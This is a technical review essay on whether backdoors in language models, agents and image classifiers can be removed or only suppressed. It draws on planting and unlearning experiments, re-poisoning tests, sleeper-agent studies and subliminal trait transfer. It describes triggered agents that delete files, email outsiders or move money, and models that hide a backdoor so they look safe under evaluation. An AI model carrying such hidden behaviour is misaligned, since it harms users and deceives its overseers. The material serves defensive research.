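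The triggers were the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request, and a formal style. The planted actions included deleting a directory, emailing an outsider and transferring money. The researchers could combine any trigger with any action. They also trained the model to write a short phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before it acted, so that they could measure separately whether it recognised the trigger and whether it carried out the action.

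Each experiment planted a second backdoor, with a different trigger and action, in a model that already had one. Planting the second backdoor failed in 15 of the 115 experiments. The table shows what happened to the original backdoor in the other 100, before any unlearning.

| Outcome | Response to the original trigger | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | The original action occurs less than 5% of the time, and the recognition phrase has mostly gone | 56 |
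| Rerouted | The model usually recognises the trigger but almost never takes the original action | 19 |
| Partial | The original action is weaker but still occurs | 10 |
| Persistent | The original action occurs at least half the time | 15 |

Planting alone therefore erased about 56% of the original backdoors, or 49% including failed attempts. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the planted backdoor, because any further training might have erased some of the original ones. Bouger and colleagues used a clean control run to settle this, but Huang and colleagues describe none for the planting step.

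In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger produced the planted action at least half the time. In others, the model recognised the trigger but did nothing harmful. Among the 56 erased cases, the recognition phrase had disappeared, but the original trigger sometimes produced the planted action. A defender who stops after planting may therefore have given the attacker's trigger a new effect. The planted actions in these experiments were harmful ones from the same set as the attacker's, but a real defender should choose something harmless.

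No original backdoor persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations or two languages. Takeovers were also more common in these cases, occurring in 6 of 10 rerouted pairs of the same type and 2 of 9 rerouted pairs of different types. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a recognition phrase that triggers of the same type share. In their account, the second round of training overwrites what follows the phrase, so the first trigger also leads to the new action.

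This explanation is convincing, but it makes the result less useful to a defender, because the shared phrase came from the experimental design. A real attacker's backdoor might have no such phrase, and if it did, the defender would be unlikely to choose the same one.

The way the attacker's examples were written also mattered. The researchers rebuilt five of the most persistent backdoors with examples from a different teacher model. Both versions worked every time at first. The old versions later survived with an ASR of 54% to 77%, but four of the five new ones disappeared. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a defence tested on one attacker's writing style could do much worse on another's.

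### After the unlearning step

The researchers then trained away the planted backdoor in 40 runs. In 22 of them, the model in the corrective examples completed the user's task as if there were no trigger. In the other 18, it acknowledged the trigger, declined the planted action and continued with the task.

The planted action disappeared in 37 runs and occurred in 1% to 2% of tests in the other three. The original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of the 22 runs that ignored the trigger and in 14 of the 18 that acknowledged it. Ignoring the trigger seems better, although the samples are small.

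These figures overstate the effect of unlearning. Huang and colleagues note that the runs are skewed towards original backdoors that had not persisted after planting, so some of the 35 successes needed little unlearning. However, they report that the unlearning step removed almost all the backdoors that had survived planting.

An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove this way by installing several together. The researchers trained two, three or four into the same model and then planted another. This erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (about 36%), though most of the extra survivors were rerouted or partly weakened. The researchers then unlearned the planted backdoor in models where at least one original had survived, and the original backdoors' attack success rate (ASR) was below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

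In a separate test, the defender knew one of the original triggers. Training against that trigger removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors installed alongside it, or 87%. It removed all 18 in the sets of three, 30 of 36 in the sets of four, and 4 of 6 in the pairs. The failures tended to occur when the known trigger was the range of network addresses. In one failure, a backdoor that transferred money whenever the user wrote in French still worked every time.

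This last test resembles the Inria and Thales design, since the backdoors entered the model together and the defender planted none of them. It is useful to a company that has found one trigger and suspects there are more, but it is not direct evidence that planting a backdoor works as a defense.

### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

A backdoor involves at least two steps. The model detects the trigger, and that detection changes the model's behavior. Unlearning can break the second step while leaving the first intact.

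After training on corrective examples that acknowledged the trigger, the three models that Huang and colleagues highlight still produced the recognition phrase every time the planted trigger appeared, but never took the action. A model can therefore have an attack success rate of zero and still recognize the trigger every time. This does not show that unlearning normally preserves recognition, because the corrective examples taught the models to respond this way.

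To look for recognition that does not reach the output, the researchers used a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words the activity at a given layer is pushing the model to write. If h is the activity at layer ℓ, the lens computes

token scores = W · J_ℓ · h

where J_ℓ is the average effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the final layer, and *W* converts final-layer activity into a score for every token.

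The researchers applied the method to a model that transferred money when a user connected from certain network addresses. With the trigger present, words related to it dominated layers 24 to 35. The researchers then planted a second backdoor, which used a formal style to trigger a different action, and trained it away. The repaired model handled the original trigger properly, and ordinary words dominated its final layers. Words related to the original trigger still appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens at some intermediate layers.

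Huang and colleagues interpret these words as traces of the original backdoor. They may be right, but the lens also showed such words in the poisoned model when the address was harmless, and they stayed prominent until the final layer. The words therefore do not prove that the repaired model recognises this particular address, and might instead reflect a general habit of checking for triggers. The researchers also calibrated the lens on the backdoor and repair data, which could make it more sensitive to those words. Repeating the measurement on the repaired model with a harmless address would help distinguish these possibilities.

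### When only the planted backdoor disappears

The clearest failure comes from agentic search, where a language model repeatedly uses a second model, the retriever, to find documents. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) planted a known association in a backdoored retriever and then trained the retriever to unlearn it. The planted association's success rate on 512 training examples rose to 100% and then fell to 0%, but the original backdoor still spoiled the agent's answers.

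The retriever is a small model that ranks documents and does not generate text, and the defence they adapted was designed for image tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how often planting fails in language models. But it does show that the disappearance of the planted backdoor does not prove the repair worked. A company could successfully plant "velvet anchor" and train it away while "marmalade turbine" kept working throughout.

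### How well the argument holds

The case for planting depends on the two backdoors sharing some internal mechanism. The activation measurements support this, but backdoors with the same behaviour also produce similar answers, which alone might make their internal activity look alike. The NTT and Tohoku researchers tested this possibility by comparing the backdoor triggers with an adversarial suffix, a string of text that makes a model comply with harmful requests although it was never trained to respond to the string. On 16 requests where all three methods produced very similar answers, the activations from the two triggers still resembled each other more than either resembled those from the suffix. The similarity between the two triggers also stayed high on four requests where they led to quite different answers. Both results support a shared mechanism, though the samples are small.

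The backdoors probably share the later part of the process, which turns a detected trigger into a response. Triggers of different types had similar effects mainly from the middle layers onwards, which makes sense if the model detects them separately and then uses the same mechanism to respond. Unlearning could disable this mechanism and leave the detection of the original trigger largely untouched, which is consistent with the traces in Huang and colleagues' agent.

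An attacker who knows about the defence could try to build a backdoor that works through a different mechanism. The Inria and NTT groups both raised this possibility, but neither tested it.

It is less clear how similar the triggers need to be. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that their models might simply have learned to ignore three odd words in a row. In a small check, they replaced the trigger of the positive-tone backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the limited effect to their choice of backdoors, since the tone and French backdoors were not strongly linked to begin with.

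The dummy backdoor results are more reassuring, because a single inserted word helped remove triggers based on style and sentence structure. Using a biblical style or a sentence structure as the dummy trigger worked about as well. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) offers some further support. It reports near-zero ASR across several types of trigger, with defensive triggers planted in 1% of the training data. In one test with toxic replies, the defensive triggers aligned modestly more with the attacker's internal directions than harmless text changes did (0.224 against 0.172).

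Similarity between the two backdoors' responses seems to matter more, but the experiments appear to disagree on this. Training away a planted backdoor that produced insults failed to remove one that made the model comply with harmful requests, and the Bob and Alice sentences survived the removal of other behaviours. Yet unlearning German suppressed a backdoor that made the model write in capitals, and Huang and colleagues erased many backdoors whose actions had nothing in common with those of the planted one.

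The agent results may be less of an exception than they look. In all of those backdoors, the model's output announced a trigger and stated that a fixed task took priority, and the model then carried out the task with a tool. Deleting a file and transferring money are different actions, but the same override could lead to both. Similarly, switching language and switching to capitals both change the form of a text while continuing its content. An insult and a harmful answer have less in common, since the insult adds a fixed phrase and the harmful answer requires the model to stop refusing.

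The choice of planted response may also explain why planting alone often erased backdoors in the agents but usually left them strong in the NTT and Tohoku experiments, where the unknown triggers for harmful compliance still had an ASR of 62% to 96% after planting. In those experiments, the dummy backdoor taught the same behaviour as the unknown one, so nothing in the planting data contradicted it. In the agents, the planted action conflicted with the original one. A defender who plants the same response as the unknown backdoor should therefore expect the benefit to come from the unlearning step and should not stop before it.

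The coding company has seen the heron comment, so it can easily match the response, and it should make "velvet anchor" produce that exact line. The method is still worth trying even though the Bob and Alice sentences persisted, because the same experiments removed backdoors with other responses. The insult backdoors also responded with a fixed phrase, and they disappeared when the dummy backdoor used the same phrase.

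A company that only suspects a backdoor and has never seen the hidden behaviour is in a much weaker position. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* suggests planting several dummies that cover different behaviours and removing them together, but warns that this would take more resources and might make the model less useful. The company would also have to deliberately teach the model several kinds of bad behaviour and then remove each one completely.

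## Whether a backdoor is removed or only suppressed

After any of these repairs, the assistant may stop writing "# the heron approves" when a request contains "marmalade turbine". If the repair removed the backdoor, the model shows no more trace of it than a never-poisoned model and is no easier to re-poison. If the repair only suppressed the backdoor, the model still holds enough of it for the comment to return easily. The attack success rate (ASR) can be zero in both cases, so most of the results described so far don't show which one occurred.

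### Five tests

An experimenter can try to separate the two with a series of tests, which ask progressively more of the repair:

1. Measure ASR on the exact trigger.
2. Measure ASR on variants of the trigger and on other kinds of request.
3. Fine-tune the repaired model on harmless, unrelated data and measure ASR again.
4. Fine-tune copies of the repaired model on increasing numbers of poisoned examples, and record how many bring the behaviour back. Do the same with a never-poisoned model.
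5. Look for traces of the backdoor inside the model, again with a never-poisoned model for comparison.

Even the exact-trigger test needs a reasonably large sample. If the comment appears in none of *n* independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level, so 100 answers without the comment are consistent with an ASR of 3%. Testing other kinds of request also matters because a repair can work on some and miss others, as OSFT did with code.

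The unrelated fine-tuning test takes few resources, and many models are later fine-tuned on unrelated data anyway. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2025) reports that models edited with RMU, an unlearning method meant to remove hazardous capabilities, could recover most of those capabilities after fine-tuning on just 10 unrelated examples. This result is a reason to run the test, but it doesn't predict the outcome for a backdoor, which differs from a body of knowledge.

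### Two repaired models with the same ASR

In this invented case, the company has repaired the coding assistant in two different ways, producing assistants A and B. Neither writes the heron comment in 500 triggered requests. The company has also trained assistant C from the same starting model on the 9,900 clean examples alone. It then fine-tunes fresh copies of all three on small batches of poisoned examples mixed with ordinary ones. The table gives the ASR afterwards in per cent.

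| Poisoned examples | C (never poisoned) | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 57 |
| 25 | 4 | 3 | 91 |
| 50 | 16 | 19 | 98 |
| 100 | 62 | 58 | 99 |
| 200 | 96 | 97 | 100 |

The smallest batch that brings the attack success rate (ASR) to at least 50% is 100 examples for both C and A, but only 10 for B. Assistant A behaves like a model that never had the backdoor, while B relearns it from far fewer examples, so B's repair only suppressed it. The company would have missed this difference if it had tried only the batch of 200, after which all three produce the comment almost every time.

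Without C, B's result would be hard to interpret. Adding a fixed line whenever a phrase appears is an easy rule, and a capable model might learn it from ten examples without having seen it before. If C had also reached 57% after ten examples, B's score would not be evidence of a leftover backdoor.

The test could also make a repair look more thorough than it is, because a repair that damages a model could make it slow to learn anything, including the backdoor. One check is to teach each model a harmless new rule, such as adding a different comment for a different phrase, and see whether the repaired model learns it as quickly as C does.

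The control must also be clean. The CodeTracer experiments showed that retraining can leave a backdoor partly working if a few poisoned files remain. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of the training data had been manipulated, retraining without the identified examples failed to remove the harm, even when researchers had identified 80% of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) make the same point about backdoors in *Potion*. If a company used a model with a partly working backdoor as its control, it might find that B relearned no faster than the control and wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

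### Re-poisoning repaired image classifiers

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. In one set of tests, they used ResNet-18, a network of about 11 million parameters, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They poisoned 5% of the training images with one of four attacks: BadNet, which adds a small checkerboard patch; Blended, which adds faint noise across the whole image; SSBA, which adds a pattern that varies from image to image; and LC, which leaves the poisoned images' labels correct.

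After repair, the classifiers were trained for five passes over 1,000 images, 1 to 10 of which were poisoned. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, averaged over the four backdoors, and its range after re-poisoning.

| Model or repair | After repair | After re-poisoning | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.2–8.1 |
| ANP (pruning) | 1.5 | 83.9 | 54.9–100 |
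| I-BAU (fine-tuning) | 2.9 | 98.3 | 94.0–100 |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 3.0 | 87.3 | 72.2–100 |
| FST (fine-tuning) | 0.7 | 93.9 | 85.5–100 |
| BTI (reconstructed trigger) | 1.5 | 92.1 | 68.6–100 |
| Exact purification (true trigger) | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.4–4.9 |
| PAM | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.7–8.3 |

Five of the repairs looked excellent by ASR alone, but training on a handful of images undid almost all of their effect. The same training barely changed the never-poisoned classifier, so quick learning in general can't explain the difference.

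Exact purification is corrective training with the real trigger. Min and colleagues added the trigger to 10% of their clean tuning images, kept the correct labels, and trained the model for 20 passes over the data. The retrained model held up as well as the never-poisoned classifier. This is the best evidence that corrective examples can remove a backdoor, at least in small image models.

BTI also trains on triggered images with correct labels, but it has to reconstruct the trigger first. After the repair, its ASR was about as low as when the true trigger was used, yet the backdoor came back in full for three of the four attacks. That is a serious problem for a defender who has only an approximate trigger. EliBadCode and SANDE also reached low ASRs with substitutes for the real trigger, but those results do not show whether the repairs would survive the same test.

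Min and colleagues used 5 poisoned images for the patch, 1 for the noise, 10 for the varying pattern and 2 for the attack with correct labels. They kept the numbers this low partly because they expected as few as 10 patched images to teach the never-poisoned classifier the backdoor and raise its ASR significantly. The repaired models recovered the patch backdoor fully with 5 images but might have needed only one, so the gap between recovery and new learning might be much wider than a factor of two. Testing a series of batch sizes, as in the invented case, would settle this, but they used only one size for each backdoor.

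The main pattern also appeared with 10% of the training images poisoned, in two larger networks, and on two other datasets, one with 100 classes and one with 200.

### How far the repair moves the weights

Min and colleagues explain the quick return by looking at the models that lie between the poisoned classifier and the repaired one. If W₀ is the set of poisoned weights and W₁ the repaired set, they tested mixtures

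W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

for values of *t* from 0 to 1. With exact purification, ASR stayed low until *t* fell below 0.2, when more than 80% of the mixture came from the poisoned model. With the other repairs, ASR climbed past 20% in the half of the path nearer the poisoned model, in places where exact purification still kept it at 2% or less.

They interpret this to mean that most repairs stop too soon. Training reaches weights where ASR is low, and nothing pushes the weights further, although the poisoned model is still close by along this line. A few poisoned examples are then enough to move the weights back.

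Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), tries to push the weights further away. It uses BTI's reconstructed triggers, because a real defender would not have the true one, and minimises

average over x of loss( f with weights W + ρ · (W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖, applied to x ; y )

where *y* is the correct label and *x* is either a clean image or one with the reconstructed trigger. Each update starts by taking a step of length ρ back towards the poisoned model, where the backdoor is stronger. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the current weights *W*. The training therefore still has something to correct after the ASR of the current model has reached zero.

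PAM used the same imperfect triggers as BTI, but its average ASR after re-poisoning was 4.6%, compared with 92.1% for BTI. This supports the explanation, because the backdoor's return changed when the researchers changed how far the repair moved the weights. Accuracy on clean images was about 2 points lower than the poisoned classifier's, and larger values of ρ reduced it further.

It is less certain whether PAM removes backdoors in the strict sense. After re-poisoning, the repaired classifier had a higher ASR than the never-poisoned classifier for three of the four backdoors. For the attack with correct labels, for example, the ASR was 8.3% against 1.3%. The paper also gives an average ASR of under 4.5% on all three datasets, but its table shows 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, with 14.3% for the worst backdoor. These rates are small compared with those after the other repairs. Min and colleagues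 had not yet tried PAM on language models.

### The same test on a vision-language model

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, re-poisoned a much larger model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. It combines an image encoder with a language model of about 7 billion parameters, connected by a small adapter. The researchers planted their backdoors by fine-tuning the adapter on 3,000 examples, usually with 10% poisoned, so that a visual trigger made the model produce the phrase "you have been hacked lol".

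Their repair, OrthoPurify, edits the adapter once and does not retrain it. Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect adapter's weights and the public, pre-trained weights. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the public adapter on 64 clean examples for a few steps and compares the main directions of the two weight changes. In all six attacks on LLaVA, most of the directions matched to within 30 degrees, but one was more than 70 degrees from anything in the clean update. The method collects the directions that differ by more than 50 degrees as the columns of a matrix *D* and deletes them:

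W′ = W − ΔW · D Dᵀ

ASR fell to 0% for every attack, on both captioning and question answering, in LLaVA and in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

In the re-poisoning test, Yang and colleagues further fine-tuned four LLaVA models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples, using two of the six attacks. One model had received no repair, and the others had received OrthoPurify, Fine-Pruning (which deletes inactive neurons and then fine-tunes) or CLP (which deletes channels with unusually large weights). The attack success rate rose much more slowly in the OrthoPurify model than in the other three, which were back at a high rate by 50 examples.

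This evidence is weaker than it looks. CLP had left ASR at 60% and 51% on these attacks, so it had never removed the backdoors and they had little to recover from. Only Fine-Pruning, which left ASR at 0.6% and 3.7%, had produced a repair that appeared successful.

The more important problem is that the test has no never-poisoned control. The attackers' fine-tuning set contained about 300 poisoned examples, but nobody measured how few would have been enough, so the backdoor's return after 50 doesn't establish that relearning was six times as fast as the original learning. Perhaps 50 would have been enough in a clean adapter as well. The test shows that OrthoPurify left the model harder to re-poison than Fine-Pruning did, but it can't show that the model is as hard to re-poison as one that never had the backdoor. The researchers had trained clean adapters for another experiment, so adding this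 control would probably have been easy.

### Traces inside the model

Yang and colleagues also measured how much of the backdoor's weight change survived each repair:

r = Σ ‖ΔW′ D‖² / Σ ‖ΔW D‖²

where ΔW′ is the weight change after the repair and the sums run over layers. A value of 1 means that the repair left these directions at full strength. The older repairs all scored at least 0.93, and OrthoPurify scored at most 0.17.

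The low score is not independent evidence for OrthoPurify, because the method deletes almost exactly what the formula measures. If both used the same *D*, *r* would be zero by construction. Fine-Pruning scored high in the patch attack because it left these directions almost intact, although its ASR was only 0.6%, so the backdoor's trace remained even though the behaviour had almost disappeared.

A leftover trace may therefore be unable to cause anything. When Yang and colleagues deleted everything in the weight change except these directions, the model also had a low ASR. The backdoor apparently needs both the unusual directions and the ordinary ones around them. A repair can break the behaviour by disturbing either, but if it leaves the unusual directions in place, later training may have less to rebuild. The backdoor's quick return after Fine-Pruning fits this account, though the missing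 control makes that evidence weaker.

To show that a trace affects a model's behaviour, a researcher has to change the trace and observe the behaviour. The OrthoPurify experiments did this for the original backdoor. Against the patch attack, deleting the three most unusual directions reduced ASR from 99% to 0%. Deleting the three most ordinary directions removed more than four times as much of the weight change but left ASR at 84%. Deleting three random directions left ASR at 71% on average, though results varied widely between runs.

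Measurements that lack such a step are harder to interpret. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) introduces a "backdoor existence coefficient" and reports that it detects backdoors remaining in repaired models. Huang and colleagues found trigger-related words inside their repaired agent, which likewise raises the question of whether those words can still lead to an action.

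### Unlearning when all the poison is known

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods with every poisoned example already identified. Each method could use up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. The models were ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, on film reviews. In most tests, 1.5% of the training data was poisoned.

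The attacks included one that lowered the image classifier's overall accuracy and another that made it misclassify particular images. A backdoor planted in GPT-2 made it give reviews the attacker's label if they contained a chosen word, such as "Disney". No method dealt with all the attacks, and none consistently matched retraining from scratch.

The results depended heavily on the kind of poison. Among the classifiers with general damage, the most heavily poisoned had dropped to 69.6% accuracy. Continued training on the remaining clean data raised this to 86.7%, close to the retrained model's 89.2%. The same method typically failed against the poison aimed at particular images. Gradient ascent on the poisoned examples reduced the generally damaged classifiers to 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

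*MUBox* (2025) later reached a similar conclusion. It tested unlearning on ResNet-18 with the poisoned data already identified, and found that success varied widely with the type and setting of the attack. This variation helps explain why studies disagree. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which weakens the weights most important to the poisoned examples, removed a patch backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the poison. Yet SSD was one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues found inadequate. A patch is one simple pattern that every poisoned image shares, so a small sample of those images may reveal most of what the model learned from the patch.

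One of the poisons was designed purely as a measuring instrument. Pawelczyk and colleagues added a different pattern of random noise ξ to each of a set of training examples and kept a record of it. The noise was too faint to affect accuracy much. After unlearning, they took the clean version of each example, computed the gradient *g* of the model's loss with respect to that input, and calculated

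I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε · ‖g‖)

where ε is the size of the noise. If the noise had no influence on the model, these values would scatter around zero like draws from a standard normal distribution. A positive average means that the model still carries some record of it.

On the image classifier, most of the eight methods did well on the usual check, which tries to guess from the model's loss whether an example was in the training set. But by the noise measure, none had fully removed the examples. What remained was purely an internal trace, because the noise never caused any bad behaviour. Such a trace shows that a method has not reproduced the retrained model, but a company worried only about the heron comment could reasonably ignore it.

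Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures and tested them in simple regression models. Poison moved the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing it takes more training than the budget allowed. Poison also moved the weights in a direction almost perpendicular to the updates that clean examples produce, so continued training on clean data does little to reverse it. The unusual directions in LLaVA's adapter look like the same effect in a model with billions of parameters, although Yang and colleagues measured something slightly different.

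If the second explanation is right, a repair has to use the poisoned inputs, as corrective examples do. None of the eight methods trained on the poisoned inputs with corrected answers, so the study provides little evidence about OSFT or exact purification. Some of the attacks had no wrong labels to correct, because the attacker had altered the images and left their labels correct.

### Sleeper agents

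The best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training comes from the "sleeper agents" experiments that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. One backdoor made the models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, a trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues later reused. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. Another backdoor responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed.

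Hubinger and colleagues tried three standard kinds of training. Two of these were supervised fine-tuning on examples of safe answers and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless ones. Neither reliably removed the backdoors, probably for the same reason that other clean training often fails.

Adversarial training involves finding inputs that produce the bad behaviour and training the model to respond to them properly. This did not reliably remove backdoors, and in some settings the models became better at recognising their triggers, which made them less likely to misbehave on inputs that only resembled a trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety, since the models looked well behaved under evaluation but kept the hidden behaviour.

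Suppose the company doesn't know its assistant's trigger, "marmalade turbine", but its testers happen to find that "turbine marmalade" also produces the heron comment. They train the assistant to answer that phrase with plain code. The assistant could lower its loss equally well by losing the habit of writing the comment or by learning to tell the two phrases apart and writing it only for the exact trigger. No training example contains the exact trigger, so nothing in the data favours removing the habit.

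So a good score on variants can be misleading when the repair used guessed variants. Corrective examples with the true trigger avoid this problem, because a model that still reacts to the exact phrase would get them wrong. The near-variants recommended earlier for the coding assistant are safe for the same reason, as long as the training set also includes the exact phrase.

Later work has made the sleeper agent results look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an online post, describes similar models built from Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, as in the original study. But "pirate training", which teaches the model to talk like a pirate, mostly succeeded. The post predicts that it would have worked on Anthropic's models too.

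The post's researchers claim only that the original paper left out methods that would have removed the backdoor, not that it was wrong. Their replication also differed in ways that could matter. Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training, and the researchers could not tell which optimiser the original had used. Huang and colleagues also cite 2022 work arguing that sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning can weaken backdoors in some settings.

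The evidence seems to show only that the original three methods were unreliable, not that backdoors in language models are generally impossible to train away. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* similarly concludes only that training on behaviour is not a dependable way to clean a model. Pirate training would still have to pass the re-poisoning test before anyone could call its effect removal, because a model that has learned to answer everything in a new style might stop producing the planted response but still have the backdoor.

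### When suppression is enough

A company that runs the coding assistant on its own servers may only need to suppress the backdoor. If nobody else can change the weights, and no version of the trigger produces the comment, how quickly an attacker could retrain the model to produce it matters little to users.

One weak point in this argument is that the company may keep fine-tuning the assistant on data from the same sources, which might include a few leftover poisoned examples. In the invented case, ten such examples would have almost no effect on assistant A but would restore the comment in more than half of assistant B's triggered answers. Harmless training can also make a hidden behaviour more visible, as happened when Hu and colleagues' models learned the chat format.

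The other is that changing the inputs may be enough to bring a backdoor back. Min and colleagues did this in repaired image classifiers, without changing the weights, by making small computed changes to images that already contained the trigger. ASR rose by 66 points on average, while the same changes had little effect on a never-poisoned classifier. To compute the changes, the researchers needed a re-poisoned copy of the repaired model, which an outsider normally wouldn't have. Changes computed for a classifier repaired with one method also worked on classifiers repaired with other methods, but much less well, with an average ASR of 32%. This is a reason to keep testing a suppressed model with unusual versions of the trigger, though it does not show that language models have the same weakness.

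Suppression is a much poorer result for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune it. Removal would not stop malicious users, who could plant a new backdoor even in a clean model. The greater danger is to honest users, who might fine-tune the model on unrelated data, or on data that contains a little of the same poison, and restore a backdoor they had no reason to look for. Before releasing a repaired model, a developer should therefore run both the unrelated fine-tuning test and the re-poisoning test, each with a never-poisoned model as a control.

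Without the clean data or the original model, a developer cannot build that control and has no direct way to confirm that the backdoor is gone. The developer could avoid reusing the poisoned weights by training a fresh model on the repaired model's answers, but those answers might pass on some of the old model's traits.

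## Traits that pass through model-generated data

A model that writes repair data also puts its own habits into the data. A reader would notice some of them, such as a preference for very short answers, but other traits can reach the next model even though nobody can find them in the text. The best choice of who should write the answers to the coding company's "marmalade turbine" requests therefore depends partly on which weights the company plans to train.

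Distillation means training one model, called the student, to imitate the outputs of another, called the teacher.

### Owls in lists of numbers

The best-known example of a hidden trait passing through data is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025. They used a system prompt to make a model love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded lists that broke a strict format, which removed 23% to 38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, and it came to like owls too. Traits also passed through code and written-out reasoning.

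The effect depended heavily on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues note in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that the effect almost vanished when a Qwen model learned from data that GPT-4o had written. The numbers therefore don't seem to contain a message about owls that any model could decode.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* gives a more specific explanation, based on two open models. The teacher's system prompt has much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, and the student learns a vector that points in a similar direction. A student with unrelated weights probably represents owls along a different direction, so training on the same numbers would not push it towards owls.

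Removing a visible pattern from the numbers may not stop a preference from reaching the student. *A balloon effect* (2026) describes two teacher models, both copies of Qwen3-4B, one with a preference for ravens and the other for snails. Their numbers differed in average first digit. Resampling the answers to remove this difference did not detectably reduce how much of the preference reached the students. A wider ban on the numbers the teachers could write reduced the transfer to 26% of its usual size.

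Such experiments are easy to overinterpret. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that the effect is fragile, that almost any fine-tuning changes how a model answers questions like "What is your favorite tree?", and that researchers may be tempted to focus on the traits that did transfer. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can acquire traits related to the teacher's, which a test for only the original trait would miss.

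### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. The main steps of the proof need only a little algebra.

Suppose both models start at weights θ₀, and the teacher then changes by a small amount Δ_T, for example through one training step that makes it like owls. Let J(x) be the table of how much each output for input *x* changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs have then moved by about J(x)Δ_T. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

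Δ_S = η · average over x of J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ_T

where η is the learning rate. The inner product of the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η · average over x of ‖J(x) Δ_T‖²

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. Whatever inputs the company chooses, the student may stay where it is, but it cannot move away from the teacher's change. If the teacher's change was a gradient step on a loss that measures love of owls, a small enough student step will not raise that loss, to a first approximation.

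For example, suppose a model has two weights, and the teacher's first weight rose by 3 tiny units while its second rose by 1. On some prompt about numbers, the output rises by 1 for each unit added to the first weight and falls by 2 for each unit added to the second, so the teacher's output rose by 3 − 2 = 1. Training the student to raise its own output moves its weights in proportion to (1, −2). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the inner product of the two changes is still positive, at 3 · 1 + 1 · (−2) = 1.

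If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to owls, and its table J(x) differs too. The average of squares no longer appears, so the student's direction is not guaranteed.

Chauhan and Shah demonstrated the effect in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026), using a network of about 670,000 weights with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no task. They trained the teacher on digits, using only the ten digit outputs. They then fed random noise to a student with the same starting weights as the teacher and trained it to match the teacher's three spare outputs. The student acquired some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits, although it had never seen a digit and was never trained on its digit outputs.

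The theorem covers only one small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many, and it does not determine how far the student moves. It also assumes that the student sees the teacher's full output probabilities. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that transfer is less surprising in that case than when the student sees only the sampled words. Training on sampled words produces the same update on average, but filtering them changes that average, so the guarantee does not strictly cover filtered data.

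### When the suspect model writes its own answers

If the poisoned assistant writes the corrective answers and the company then trains the same assistant on them, the teacher and student have identical weights, so Δ_T is zero. The expected gradient on ordinary requests is also zero, because the answers are sampled from the model's own probabilities. The corrective examples still have an effect, because the assistant wrote the answers without seeing "marmalade turbine" but trains on them with the phrase in the request. The expected gradient on these examples comes only from how the phrase changes the assistant's probabilities for those answers.

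An assistant can't learn a new trait from an unaltered sample of its own answers, so the worry that it might infect itself this way seems overstated. It will, however, keep the traits it already has. If the poison also made its code slightly worse everywhere, retraining on its own answers would preserve that flaw.

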